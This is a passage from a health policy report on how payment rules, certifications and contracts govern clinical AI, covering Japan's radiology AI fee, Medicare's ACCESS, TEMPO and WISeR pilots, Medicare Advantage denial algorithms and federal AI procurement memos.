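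- a policy and a group responsible for AI, with regular reports to the hospital's board
- patient privacy, and telling patients when AI directly affects their care
- data security and limits on what vendors may do with the data
- continuing checks on quality
- voluntary, anonymous reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

In the part on quality, Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that before buying a tool, a hospital ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on patients like the hospital's own. After buying the tool, the hospital should test it regularly, and more often if it influences clinical decisions. Vendors should tell the hospital about updates that might call for an extra check. Joint Commission and CHAI also suggest sharing reports of AI errors through existing patient safety organisations so that hospitals can learn from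 each other.

However, they set no minimum accuracy and no fixed interval between tests. They also let hospitals rely on the vendor's monitoring tools, which makes monitoring affordable for a small hospital but leaves the vendor partly in charge of finding faults in its own software.

The recommendations are voluntary, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. In June 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certification, which is also voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas as governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring performance, and transparency and training. The certification covers the hospital's arrangements and does not validate any AI product.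 Reporting safety events to an outside body, a separate part of the guidance, is not one of the five areas.

The Joint Commission deliberately kept the requirements loose. Its executives told Healthcare Dive that a certified hospital needs some kind of register of its AI products and must track changes to them. But they dropped the idea of specifying who should sit on the governing group, because a small rural hospital may have one person doing several jobs. The hospital also decides which of its tools need oversight.

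Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital network, became the first to earn the certification. In its July announcement, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) told patients that it monitors AI tools for safety, performance and possible bias. It has probably taken more care than most, but the certificate's terms are so flexible that a payer cannot use it to compare the network's error rates with another hospital's.

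The American College of Radiology has a similar scheme. It recognises practices that keep an inventory of their algorithms and monitor their performance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools*. Christopher Wald, who chairs the college's informatics commission, says even FDA-cleared products need local testing.

A hospital without either credential loses no Medicare money. The Joint Commission could put more pressure on hospitals by moving some of the certification's requirements into its ordinary accreditation standards. But a hospital that disliked those requirements could switch to another accreditor or to state inspection, so only CMS could impose the same requirements on every hospital in Medicare.

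### Japan's radiology management fee

Japan has gone further by tying a fee to AI safety. Its national fee schedule lets hospitals with enough radiologists claim a monthly management fee for each patient who has a scan, on top of the price of the scan. The government has long attached conditions to this fee. In 2008 it raised the fee's second tier from 87 to 180 points, at ¥10 a point, and required hospitals to report at least 80% of CT, MRI and nuclear medicine results by the next working day, according to a history by the Japan Radiological Society (2026).

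In 2022 the government raised the top tier from 300 to 340 points and added "appropriate safety management" of AI software to the tier's conditions. *Safety and Operational Management of Diagnostic Imaging Support Software at a Certified Facility* (2024), by the radiologist Yoshiyuki Watanabe, explains that the hospital must follow the relevant medical society's guideline and put a full-time radiologist in charge. In 2024 the government renamed the top tier and extended the AI condition to a new tier just below it.

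The Japan Radiological Society's *Guideline on the Clinical Use of AI-Based Diagnostic Imaging Support Software* (2025) sets out the work. The responsible radiologist has to:

- keep a register of each AI product, with its maker, users, start date and maintenance
- tell users about the warnings, purpose and tested performance on its label, and about any changes to them
- define how the hospital will use it and what happens to its output
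- train users before they start and at regular intervals, and attend the society's course once a year
- check regularly that users follow the label
- survey users about once a year, fix problems and report them to the manufacturer
- report regularly to the society on how the hospital uses AI

Under the guideline, hospitals should also let the doctor judge each result rather than set a blanket rule for accepting the software's findings, and the doctor's report should mention when AI was used. But the listed duties do not include counting the software's errors on the hospital's own patients. The yearly survey would probably reveal a program that annoys radiologists with false alarms, though it is much less likely to reveal one that misses cancers the radiologists also miss.

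The checks seem to rely mainly on paperwork. A hospital notifies the government's regional health bureau that it meets the conditions, and the bureau can inspect the hospital and demand repayment. The society also certifies hospitals item by item, based on what they file. Since January 2023 it has published a list of AI software that needs safety management, which makes it fairly easy to tell which products the responsible radiologist has to manage. The first entries included programs for detecting brain aneurysms and lung nodules.

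It is uncertain how many hospitals qualify because of their AI management. The society's 2021 list of 512 certified hospitals is for MRI safety, a separate item, and predates the AI condition. Eligibility rules limit the number to at most a few hundred of Japan's 8,000 or so hospitals. The top tier is open only to advanced treatment hospitals, mostly university hospitals, with at least six full-time radiologists. The next tier requires an emergency centre and at least three full-time radiologists. Japan has fewer than 100 advanced treatment hospitals and roughly 300 emergency centres, and some hospitals are both. Smaller hospitals can use the same software without this incentive.

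The fee is large enough to give hospitals a reason to meet the AI condition. At the 2022 prices, a top-tier hospital that failed the condition but still qualified for the 180-point tier would have lost ¥1,600 per patient per month. For 2,000 patients, that is ¥3.2 million a month, which would probably cover much of the responsible radiologist's salary. The fee is the same whether or not AI read a particular scan, so it gives the hospital no reason to run the software unnecessarily. It is unknown whether the AI condition has reduced errors.

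A newer Japanese rule pays for use instead. The imaging magazine INNERVISION (2026) explains that, under the 2026 fee revision, a hospital can count each medical clerk as 1.2 people when it claims a staffing fee if most of its doctors and clerks use generative AI every day to draft documents. This gives hospitals a reason to spread the software, but careful proofreading of the drafts would not increase the credit.

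### Why some rules worked better than others

| Rule | Who had to act | How it was checked | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT dose features | Scanner makers and owners | Code on the claim, accreditor's review | 15% of the technical fee | Still in force, effect on doses unknown |
| Imaging accreditation | Imaging offices | Private accreditor | The whole technical fee | No clear effect on access, effect on quality unknown |
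| Certified records | Vendors, then doctors and hospitals | Product test, self-reports, audits | Large bonuses, later cuts of up to 3% for doctors | Much faster adoption, modest safety gains |
| Hospital-acquired harms | Hospital staff | Hospital's own billing codes | Often nothing | No measurable effect on two infections |
| Decision support for scans | Doctors who order scans | Code on another provider's claim | The whole claim, in theory | Never enforced, then withdrawn |
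| Japan's AI condition | A named radiologist | Filings, society certification, possible inspection | ¥1,600 per patient per month in the example | Effect on errors unknown |

The evidence of changed behaviour is strongest for the records programme, which also paid by far the most. CMS managed to administer the scanner and accreditation rules, but nobody has shown that these rules made patients safer. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of inexpensive checks, sensible allocation of work and large payments, though each seems to have mattered.

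Compliance was easiest to check where one test covered many users. A scanner model can be checked once for a dose alert, and a laboratory can test record software once for thousands of hospitals. Decision support, by contrast, required proof for every order. Easy checks did not guarantee that a rule would work, however. The rule on hospital harms used codes already on the claim but had no measurable effect on the two infections.

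The rules that lasted also assigned the work to those who gained financially from it. A scanner's owner pays for the upgrade and then receives the full fee. A Japanese hospital pays its radiologist to manage the AI software and collects the management fee. Under the decision-support rule, by contrast, the ordering doctor had to do the work but had little financial reason to, because the radiologist risked losing payment.

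The size of the penalty is harder to get right. Medicare often took nothing from a hospital whose patient caught an infection, so the hospital had little reason to change. Expelling a hospital from Medicare, at the other extreme, could leave a town without emergency care. A 15% payment cut is large enough to justify a software upgrade, and CMS can apply it without stopping anyone from getting a scan.

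## What is Medicare testing by paying for results?

Medicare's rules on scanners, imaging clinics and record software tied payment to equipment and procedures that Congress expected to make care safer. In July 2026 CMS began a ten-year trial of paying for improvements in patients' health instead, leaving the method largely to the organisation that treats them. The programme, Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS), covers technology-based care for long-term conditions. An organisation might use an app that delivers therapy under a clinician's supervision, or AI-guided exercises for back pain. The organisation needs no billing code for the software because Medicare pays for managing the condition.

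### Who can join and what counts as success

Most organisations that can bill Medicare for doctors' services may apply, but laboratories and equipment suppliers may not, according to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Each organisation must appoint a physician as medical director, and the clinicians who provide or supervise care must be individually enrolled in Medicare. Patients in traditional Medicare can join with or without a referral.

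CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms through 2027. The yearly amounts below are maximums and include the patient's 20% share.

| Conditions | First year | Later years | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of abnormal cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic pressure (the higher number) below 130, or at least 15 points lower |
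| Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or disease of the arteries | $420 | $210 | For diabetes, average blood sugar (HbA1c) below 7.5%, or one percentage point lower |
| Muscle, bone or joint pain lasting over three months | $180 | None | For lower back pain, 8 points lower on a 100-point disability scale |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | For moderate or worse depression, 5 points lower on a standard questionnaire |

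A patient counts as a success only if the organisation reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. For example, someone with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 33 must lower their blood pressure and lose at least 5% of their weight. A missing final measurement counts as a failure, and patients who quit or stop responding stay in the calculation, so an organisation can't improve its results by losing track of patients who do badly.

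The organisation reports starting values within 60 days, further values about every three months, and a final set. The starting values set each patient's targets and help decide whether Medicare pays the first-year rate or the lower one. The final values determine whether the patient met the targets. The quarterly values themselves do not affect the payment, but failing to send them on time can lower the organisation's success rate and stop it from billing for the patient. For pain and depression, the organisation can take the final measurement up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later relapse does not cancel the success, though CMS uses the later values for monitoring and audits.

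### One patient's payment

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman joins with a systolic blood pressure of 160, a healthy and stable weight, and no other qualifying condition. Medicare's share of the $360 for her first year is $288. She pays the other $72, unless the organisation has chosen to waive this charge for all its patients.

Medicare pays $24 a month for six months, or $144, and withholds the other $144 until the year is over. Her target is 145 or lower. If she were the organisation's only patient and finished at 143, Medicare would pay the withheld $144, for a total of $288. If she finished at 150, the organisation would keep the first $144 but get nothing more.

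Medicare bases the payment for each patient on the success rate of all the organisation's patients. The organisation earns the full amount if at least half of them succeed. If fewer succeed, the payment falls in proportion, but never by more than half.

| Patients who met all their targets | Paid during the year | Released afterwards | Total from Medicare per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | $144 | $144 | $288 |
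| 40% | $144 | $86.40 | $230.40 |
| 25% or less | $144 | $0 | $144 |

The woman who finished at 150 would therefore still earn the organisation $288 if enough of its other patients succeeded.

Under this formula, the financial reward for helping one more patient depends on how many the organisation has already helped. With 100 patients like her and a success rate between 25% and 50%, each additional success raises the total payment by $576, twice what Medicare pays for her whole year. Above 50%, another success adds nothing, so an organisation confident of 60 successes has no direct financial reason to work on the 40 hardest cases. CMS plans to raise the threshold eventually and to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are. These changes should restore some of the incentive.

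### Rare harm behind a good average

An organisation can meet its targets and still make serious mistakes. Suppose software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs for 1,000 patients, 600 of whom meet their targets. Three others receive too high a dose, faint and break a hip. Medicare pays the organisation in full, just as it would have if nobody had fallen, because the success rate is above 50%.

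Some overtreated patients would count as successes. The blood pressure target is a final reading below 130, with no lower limit, so a frail patient whose pressure drops to 95 meets the target. The blood sugar target for diabetes has no lower limit either, although very low blood sugar can be dangerous. Both targets seem easy to fix, for example by adding a safe minimum.

CMS says it will check claims and clinical data for signs of excessive treatment and may remove organisations that persistently overtreat. Each organisation's medical director must help develop a written safety plan with procedures for reporting concerns, managing adverse events and moving patients to more intensive care. If the patient consents, the organisation must also try to send updates to the patient's usual doctor, who can bill about $30 for reviewing each one, up to roughly $100 a year.

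These safeguards could catch many harms, particularly a fall that leads to a hospital claim. But CMS would have to notice a pattern of such harms and connect it to the software. The monthly ACCESS claim carries a code for the group of conditions, so claims alone would not show which version of a program the patient had used. CMS would depend on the organisation's own reporting to learn of harms that never produce a claim.

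The formula also discourages some outside care. Medicare can cut an organisation's payment by up to a quarter if more than 10% of its patients start certain new treatments elsewhere for the same condition. For depression, the listed services include a psychiatrist's diagnostic evaluation. CMS wants to avoid paying twice, and it requires organisations to refer patients whose needs exceed what they can offer, but they still have a small financial reason to delay a referral that a worsening patient may need.

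### Easier patients

Payment by results usually tempts organisations to choose patients who will do well. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* lists, as one concern about the model, that its flat payments don't account for how ill patients are. CMS responds by measuring improvement from each patient's starting point. The woman who starts at 160 has to reach only 145, although the eventual medical goal is below 130.

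This helps, but some patients are still more attractive to the organisation than others. Someone who starts at 132 can succeed with a drop of three points, and the payment is the same. Blood pressure also varies from day to day. People who join after an unusually high reading will tend to have a lower one next time, even if the treatment does nothing, and the organisation will get credit for the fall.

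CMS has a rule for patients whose blood pressure is high only in a clinic. An organisation can start treating someone who reports having high blood pressure, but the patient has to leave if home readings do not confirm it and they do not qualify in another way. The organisation can keep up to two months of payments if it reports those readings, but must repay everything if it hides them. Organisations may also propose other reasons for excluding patients, which CMS must approve, but they cannot exclude a whole condition.

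The rule for patients whose measurements are already on target is more questionable. Medicare normally pays the lower, later-year rate for them, but CMS's application document allows the full first-year rate in the two heart and metabolic groups if another clinician referred the patient. An organisation could then earn $360 for keeping a well-controlled patient stable. Medicare has a reason to encourage referrals, but this rule also rewards an organisation for finding patients who need little help.

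### Low rates and human contact

The rates leave little money for clinicians. The rate for depression care is $15 a month, including the patient's share. If a therapist cost a hypothetical $90 an hour, two hours would use up the whole year's payment, leaving nothing for software or administration. The rate for blood pressure care is $30 a month, which also has to cover a connected cuff, though Medicare pays separately for drugs and laboratory tests.

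Rock Health's *CMS math* reports that CMS reviewed the business models of about 100 companies, and interprets the resulting rates as a push for automation over heavy clinician involvement. It also reports that many people in the industry doubted the rates could sustain a business. Companies had told Christina Farr, a digital health publisher quoted in RACmonitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms*, that the industry expected low rates.

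CMS argues that each additional activity in technology-based care costs little, and that the rates reflect the resources an organisation should need. It chose not to require any particular type or amount of patient contact beyond what is clinically appropriate, and it leaves the organisation mostly free to decide who watches the readings. This is hard to reconcile with Medicare's new rule on ordinary remote monitoring, under which Medicare will pay only for work by a practice's own employees from 2029.

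Less human contact may be fine for much of this work, since software can remind a patient to take a reading every morning and no nurse has time to do that. But automation does not reliably improve health. HFMA, the association of health care finance managers, describes a randomised trial of automated text messages that asked patients to check their blood pressure. Clinicians changed drugs more often for patients with high readings, but after six months blood pressure control was not significantly better than in the comparison group. Under payment by results, Medicare would at least not pay the full amount for such a programme if most of its patients missed their targets.

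The pressure on staffing probably matters most for unusual patients. An organisation can reach a 50% success rate with software that handles typical cases well, and a nurse who spends an hour on a confusing case may not change that rate. In *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, Barr (2026) makes a related criticism of ACCESS and three other new programmes, arguing that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems to manage it.

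### What CMS will learn, and when

CMS has built a randomised trial into ACCESS. None of the earlier Medicare payment rules on scanners, records or hospital harms had one. In the first year, about one in ten people who try to join will be placed in a control group and continue to receive ordinary Medicare care for 12 months. Independent evaluators will compare the two groups' costs, use of services and health. If ACCESS improves quality without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming quality, the government can consider making it permanent.

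The control group should let evaluators estimate how much blood pressure would have fallen anyway, but it is much less likely to help them detect rare harm. If 10,000 people tried to join, about 1,000 would be in the control group and 9,000 in ACCESS. Suppose an error injures one patient in 1,000 under ordinary care, and ACCESS doubles that risk. Evaluators would then see about one injury in the control group and 18 among ACCESS patients, where nine would be expected without the added risk. With so few cases, the difference in rates could easily be chance.

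There are no results yet. The first patients joined in July 2026, so their first year ends in July 2027, and organisations have until early September 2027 to submit those patients' final measurements. The conditions in the four groups affect about two-thirds of Medicare patients, according to Medical Economics (2026), but there is little evidence on how many have joined.

CMS is expanding the programme anyway. Vaidya's *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (2026) reports that CMS plans to add chronic lung disease (COPD), substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco in 2027. In November CMS was writing to Medicare patients about the programme, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). NCPA's *Enrollment Now Open for ACCESS to Pharmacy Care Program* (2026) describes a scheme that lets community pharmacies take part by working with GamePlan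 Medical, an existing participant.

### TEMPO and devices without FDA authorisation

FDA normally authorises a device before a payer decides whether to pay for it. The Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, which is linked to ACCESS, changes this order. Manufacturers can ask FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the rules for investigational devices, while they collect data on how the product performs.

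The pilot covers digital devices for the conditions in ACCESS that would generally need FDA authorisation but don't have it, which could include an app that treats depression. The exemption applies when the manufacturer offers the device to or through an ACCESS participant, for care that ACCESS should cover. The law firm Hogan Lovells says FDA will consider whether products could pose a serious risk to patients when choosing them for the pilot.

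In return, the manufacturer discusses with FDA any plan for limiting risks and for collecting, analysing and reporting data from real use, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. FDA may receive more data than ACCESS participants ordinarily report. Patients must give enhanced consent after learning that the device is in an FDA pilot and that FDA will see some of their data.

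Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2025), warns manufacturers that the arrangement may be temporary and that FDA will probably want them to get ordinary authorisation eventually. It sees little benefit in TEMPO for a company that already has ordinary authorisation.

Under hidden regulation, a payment rule changes what hospitals use but not what they may lawfully use. TEMPO goes further, because taking part in a payment programme helps determine whether FDA will tolerate a product at all. TEMPO would not protect sales of the depression app to private patients outside ACCESS. If poor results led CMS to expel the only ACCESS participant using the app, the maker would presumably lose the basis for its exemption, even if the app was not at fault.

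A good argument for the combination is that FDA learns how a product performs while the manufacturer still needs its permission and so has a strong reason to supply the data. As with Medicare's coverage with evidence development, patients get earlier access on condition that someone collects the missing evidence. TEMPO's conditions also apply to the software maker, whereas the other ACCESS rules mostly bind the organisation that provides the care.

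TEMPO's weakness is that patients may start using a device before there is evidence that it is safe. Real-world data from ACCESS will show whether blood pressure or depression scores improved, but without a comparison group for each device, FDA may struggle to tell whether the app, the clinicians, the drugs or the passage of time caused the improvement. TEMPO suits software whose mistakes are mild and easy to notice, but it would be a poor way to find out whether software misses suicidal patients.

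### The clinical AI roadmap

In late 2025 the health department (HHS), which includes CMS and FDA, asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the federal office that represents small businesses, passed on their concerns about payment, legal liability, training and incompatible data. AdvaMed (2026), which represents the device industry, complained to HHS that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine and had done little to clarify coverage or payment.

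After the consultation, officials chose three priorities, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*: better coordination between agencies, guidance on deploying AI, and clearer standards for evaluating it. CMS then issued an eight-page roadmap in November 2026. Bettelheim reports that it proposes paying by results for AI used in chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. The administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, and the roadmap outlines trials with states in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. AI would start with lower-risk uses and gain autonomy if the evidence supported it.

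CMS told Bettelheim that the roadmap gives direction on future payment, but the roadmap does not bind anyone by itself. The administration has avoided requiring anyone to use AI. ACCESS's terms bind the organisations that sign its participation agreement. FDA's device rules are also binding, except where FDA chooses not to enforce them. Paying for AI in primary care or expanding its autonomy would need further decisions.

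The roadmap's test for safety and effectiveness is that AI should be "better than today". This standard is appealing because many patients have untreated high blood pressure or wait months for a therapist, and comparing software with perfect care would leave them without help. The roadmap proposes that regulators weigh AI's false output, bias and security flaws against the delays and avoidable errors of existing care.

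"Better" is hard to define when the errors differ. Suppose ordinary care leaves 400 of 1,000 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure and an AI service leaves 300, but the service also gives two patients a dangerous combination of drugs that a pharmacist would have caught. The service is clearly better on the ACCESS measures. Whether it is better overall depends on how much harm the uncontrolled pressure would have done and how badly the two patients were hurt. "Today" is also vague, since a patient with a good family doctor has more to lose than one with no doctor.

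Payers would need data on serious errors to apply the standard properly, and they may not ask for much. Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* quotes one speaker, apparently an official, as saying "we don't want to build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". She wanted only the reporting needed to make sure the technology works and does no harm. Her aim is reasonable, because Medicare's attempt to make doctors consult software before ordering scans failed under its paperwork burden. But detecting rare harm takes more data than measuring average blood pressure, and ACCESS currently pays only for the latter.

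## What do purchasing contracts add?

A hospital that licenses AI software can set conditions in the contract that no billing code contains. For example, it can refuse to pay until the software works on the hospital's own scanners. Government agencies can do the same when they buy AI or hire companies that use it.

### Terms that tie the fee to performance

Suppose a hospital signs a one-year contract for stroke software at $100,000. It could divide the fee and the duties as follows.

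| Term | What the contract could require | What the vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | No payment until the software has analysed 500 of the hospital's past scans and found at least 90% of the clots | Make the software work on local scanners and patients before earning anything |
| Milestones | $40,000 after the test, $20,000 once alerts reach trained staff, $30,000 in instalments over the year | Finish the installation and the training |
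| Money held back | The last $10,000 only after a year-end check of missed clots | Keep the software accurate after the sale |
| Credits | $1,250 off the fee for each quarter below the agreed standard | Fix the fault, or accept a lower fee |
| Audit rights | Access to logs, error reports and test results for each version | Keep records that an outsider can check |
| Notice of updates | 30 days' warning, with results on a fixed set of scans, and a right to refuse the update | Test each version before release |

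Without audit rights and notice of updates, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the vendor owes it a credit. The hospital also needs its own count of missed clots, because a vendor that counts its own errors has a reason to define them narrowly.

If only 50 of the 500 scans show a clot, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a mediocre program could pass by luck. The credit may also be too small. A vendor facing a $20,000 repair would rather lose $1,250 a quarter, at least if this hospital were its only customer. A bigger credit would give the vendor more reason to make the repair, but the vendor would probably raise its price to cover the risk and dispute more of the misses.

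### WISeR, a contract that pays for refusals

Medicare's most disputed AI contracts are for deciding what Medicare will pay for. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company in each state. The companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes that cover chronic wounds. In its request for applications, the *WISeR Model RFA*, CMS sought companies that already did such reviews for other payers, including Medicare Advantage plans.

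Private insurers routinely use prior authorization, which means a doctor asks for approval before treatment, but traditional Medicare rarely has. Under WISeR, a doctor can ask first, or treat the patient and submit a claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. WISeR does not change the coverage criteria.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula for what a company earns when it refuses a request:

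Payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's recent average spending in that area when a patient received the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's regular contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It ensures that the company earns nothing for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on a score for factors such as accuracy and speed.

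Suppose the benchmark for a nerve stimulator is $17,200 and the discount is 5%. That benchmark was the national average for stimulator services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

| Company's quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | 100% | $4,085.00 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $3,880.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $3,676.50 |

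A company earns nothing for an approval, so the quality adjustment only weakly offsets the incentive to refuse. A company with the worst quality score and 112 refusals that stand would earn $411,768, slightly more than the $408,500 that a company with the best score would earn from 100 such refusals.

This is an unusual way to pay for reviews. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision on the pilot, notes that Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a guide to Medicare's pilots, calls WISeR a departure from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions.

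### Safeguards against wrongful refusals

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several rules discourage companies from refusing too much:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.
- The company is paid once per patient and service, and bears the cost of every further review.
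- The company loses its payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.
- CMS audits decisions, and can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or expel a company.

The company should normally answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved can earn an exemption from review that lasts at least a year.

The cost of repeated reviews probably deters careless refusals of cheap treatments. Refusing a treatment with a $300 benchmark would earn the company about $71, and one or two more reviews could use that up. The same reviews would use up little of the $4,085 it would earn by refusing a stimulator.

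Repayment after an appeal has a bigger gap, because it depends on someone appealing. A doctor cannot directly appeal the refusal of a request. Someone first has to provide the treatment without approval, submit the claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. If the patient gives up after the first refusal, nobody appeals and the company keeps its money. Appeals are rare even in Medicare Advantage, where they are easier to make. According to insurers' reports for 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests there and won more than 80% of those appeals at least in part.

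If a doctor resubmits a request within 120 days of the first decision and it is approved, the company's payment is canceled. Under the guide, a request resubmitted later counts as new. If a doctor collects more evidence, resubmits on day 130 and wins approval, the company would apparently keep the first payment.

The clinicians who review refusals see the software's output and work for the company that profits from the refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, cites research in which AI recommendations influenced human decisions. It is unclear how much the AI contributes. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, a single unnamed engineer said that the software resembled the text-analysis tools insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees made the final decisions.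 The second claim conflicts with GAO's reading of the rules, under which the companies' decisions bind Medicare's contractors.

### What happened in the first year

The first measured results from Medicare's prior-authorization pilot came from a research letter in JAMA. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was widest in the first three months.

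Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so a general decline in care probably does not explain the drop in targeted services. He also notes that the records were not limited to Medicare patients. The drop among people subject to WISeR may therefore have been larger.

Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Treatment would also fall if doctors stopped submitting requests or patients were stuck in a queue. The narrowing after March fits a clearing backlog, but doctors learning to file better requests would also explain it.

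About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to records that EFF obtained. CMS kept the start date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An acceptance test before launch is meant to prevent the use of unfinished software. The failure here favoured patients' access to treatment, but Innovaccer's software also caused delays, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited.

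CMS later used its contract powers. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned patterns of refusals at Virtix in Washington, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments after the company missed an extended deadline for its online portal. Genzeon and Zyter replied that they had largely fixed the problems, which they blamed mostly on a rushed start.

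The refusal rates are harder to interpret, because WISeR covers only treatments that CMS already suspected of overuse, and even an honest reviewer might approve fewer requests for those. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally, according to a Washington Post analysis that AASM, the sleep medicine academy, cites from EFF's complaint. The gap between 62% and 84% is more worrying than the low approval rates, because it suggests that many first refusals were wrong or were due to missing paperwork.

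Hanson cautions that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The best account of delay is a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, released by a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot. The hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials said prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

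WISeR's savings are also uncertain. Skin substitutes made up 83% of national spending on the targeted services in 2024, and KFF attributes the growth in that spending mainly to prices. In January 2026 CMS cut the price of most skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. This change to the fee schedule will probably save far more than the AI reviews, and it doesn't require anyone to assess individual patients.

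GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it in a party-line vote (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance. CMS may also expand the pilot. A planning document that EFF released lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions.

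### Rules for Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare Advantage plans keep whatever they save by refusing care, so they have a stronger incentive to refuse it than a WISeR company, which keeps 25%. KFF notes that several large insurers have faced congressional investigations and patient lawsuits over algorithms that raised denial rates for care after a hospital stay. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

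CMS has regulated the decisions more than the software. Since 2024, plans have had to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may use their own only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must first publish them with the supporting evidence. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. In February 2024, CMS guidance told plans that they may use algorithms to help make decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's history and condition. For example, a plan cannot end a patient's nursing home care merely because software predicted that similar patients would have gone home by then.

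CMS proposed specific safeguards for AI in these plans in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025. Undark (2026) reports that tighter time limits on prior authorization took effect on 1 January 2026 for most public-sector health plans. A plan now has seven days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. It must also give a specific reason for a refusal and publish its approval and denial rates.

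On paper, WISeR is faster and keeps the same human check. Its main disadvantage is limited disclosure, since much of what the public knows about its refusals came from a lawsuit. Neither set of rules caps the rate of wrongful denials or requires anyone to publish how often the software's recommendation was wrong. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more transparency about how these tools approve and deny claims.

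### How the US government buys AI

Federal agencies buy a lot of AI, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses it in its hospitals. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the buying rules. Its April 2025 memo M-25-22 covers buying AI, and a companion memo, M-25-21, covers using it. A third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements a presidential order against ideological bias in large language models.

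| Memo | On testing and monitoring | On other matters | Does payment depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, use | For "high-impact" AI, agencies must test before deployment, assess the effects and monitor performance | Staff training, human oversight, appeals | No, but an agency must stop using AI that does not comply |
| M-25-22, buying | Contracts should let the agency evaluate the system regularly and require notice before the vendor adds new AI features | Data rights, avoiding dependence on one vendor, preference for American AI | Only if the agency writes it into the contract |
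| M-26-04, language models | Agencies need enough documentation to judge whether a model is truthful and neutral | Acceptable-use policies, a way for users to report bad output | Yes, contracts should make compliance material to payment |

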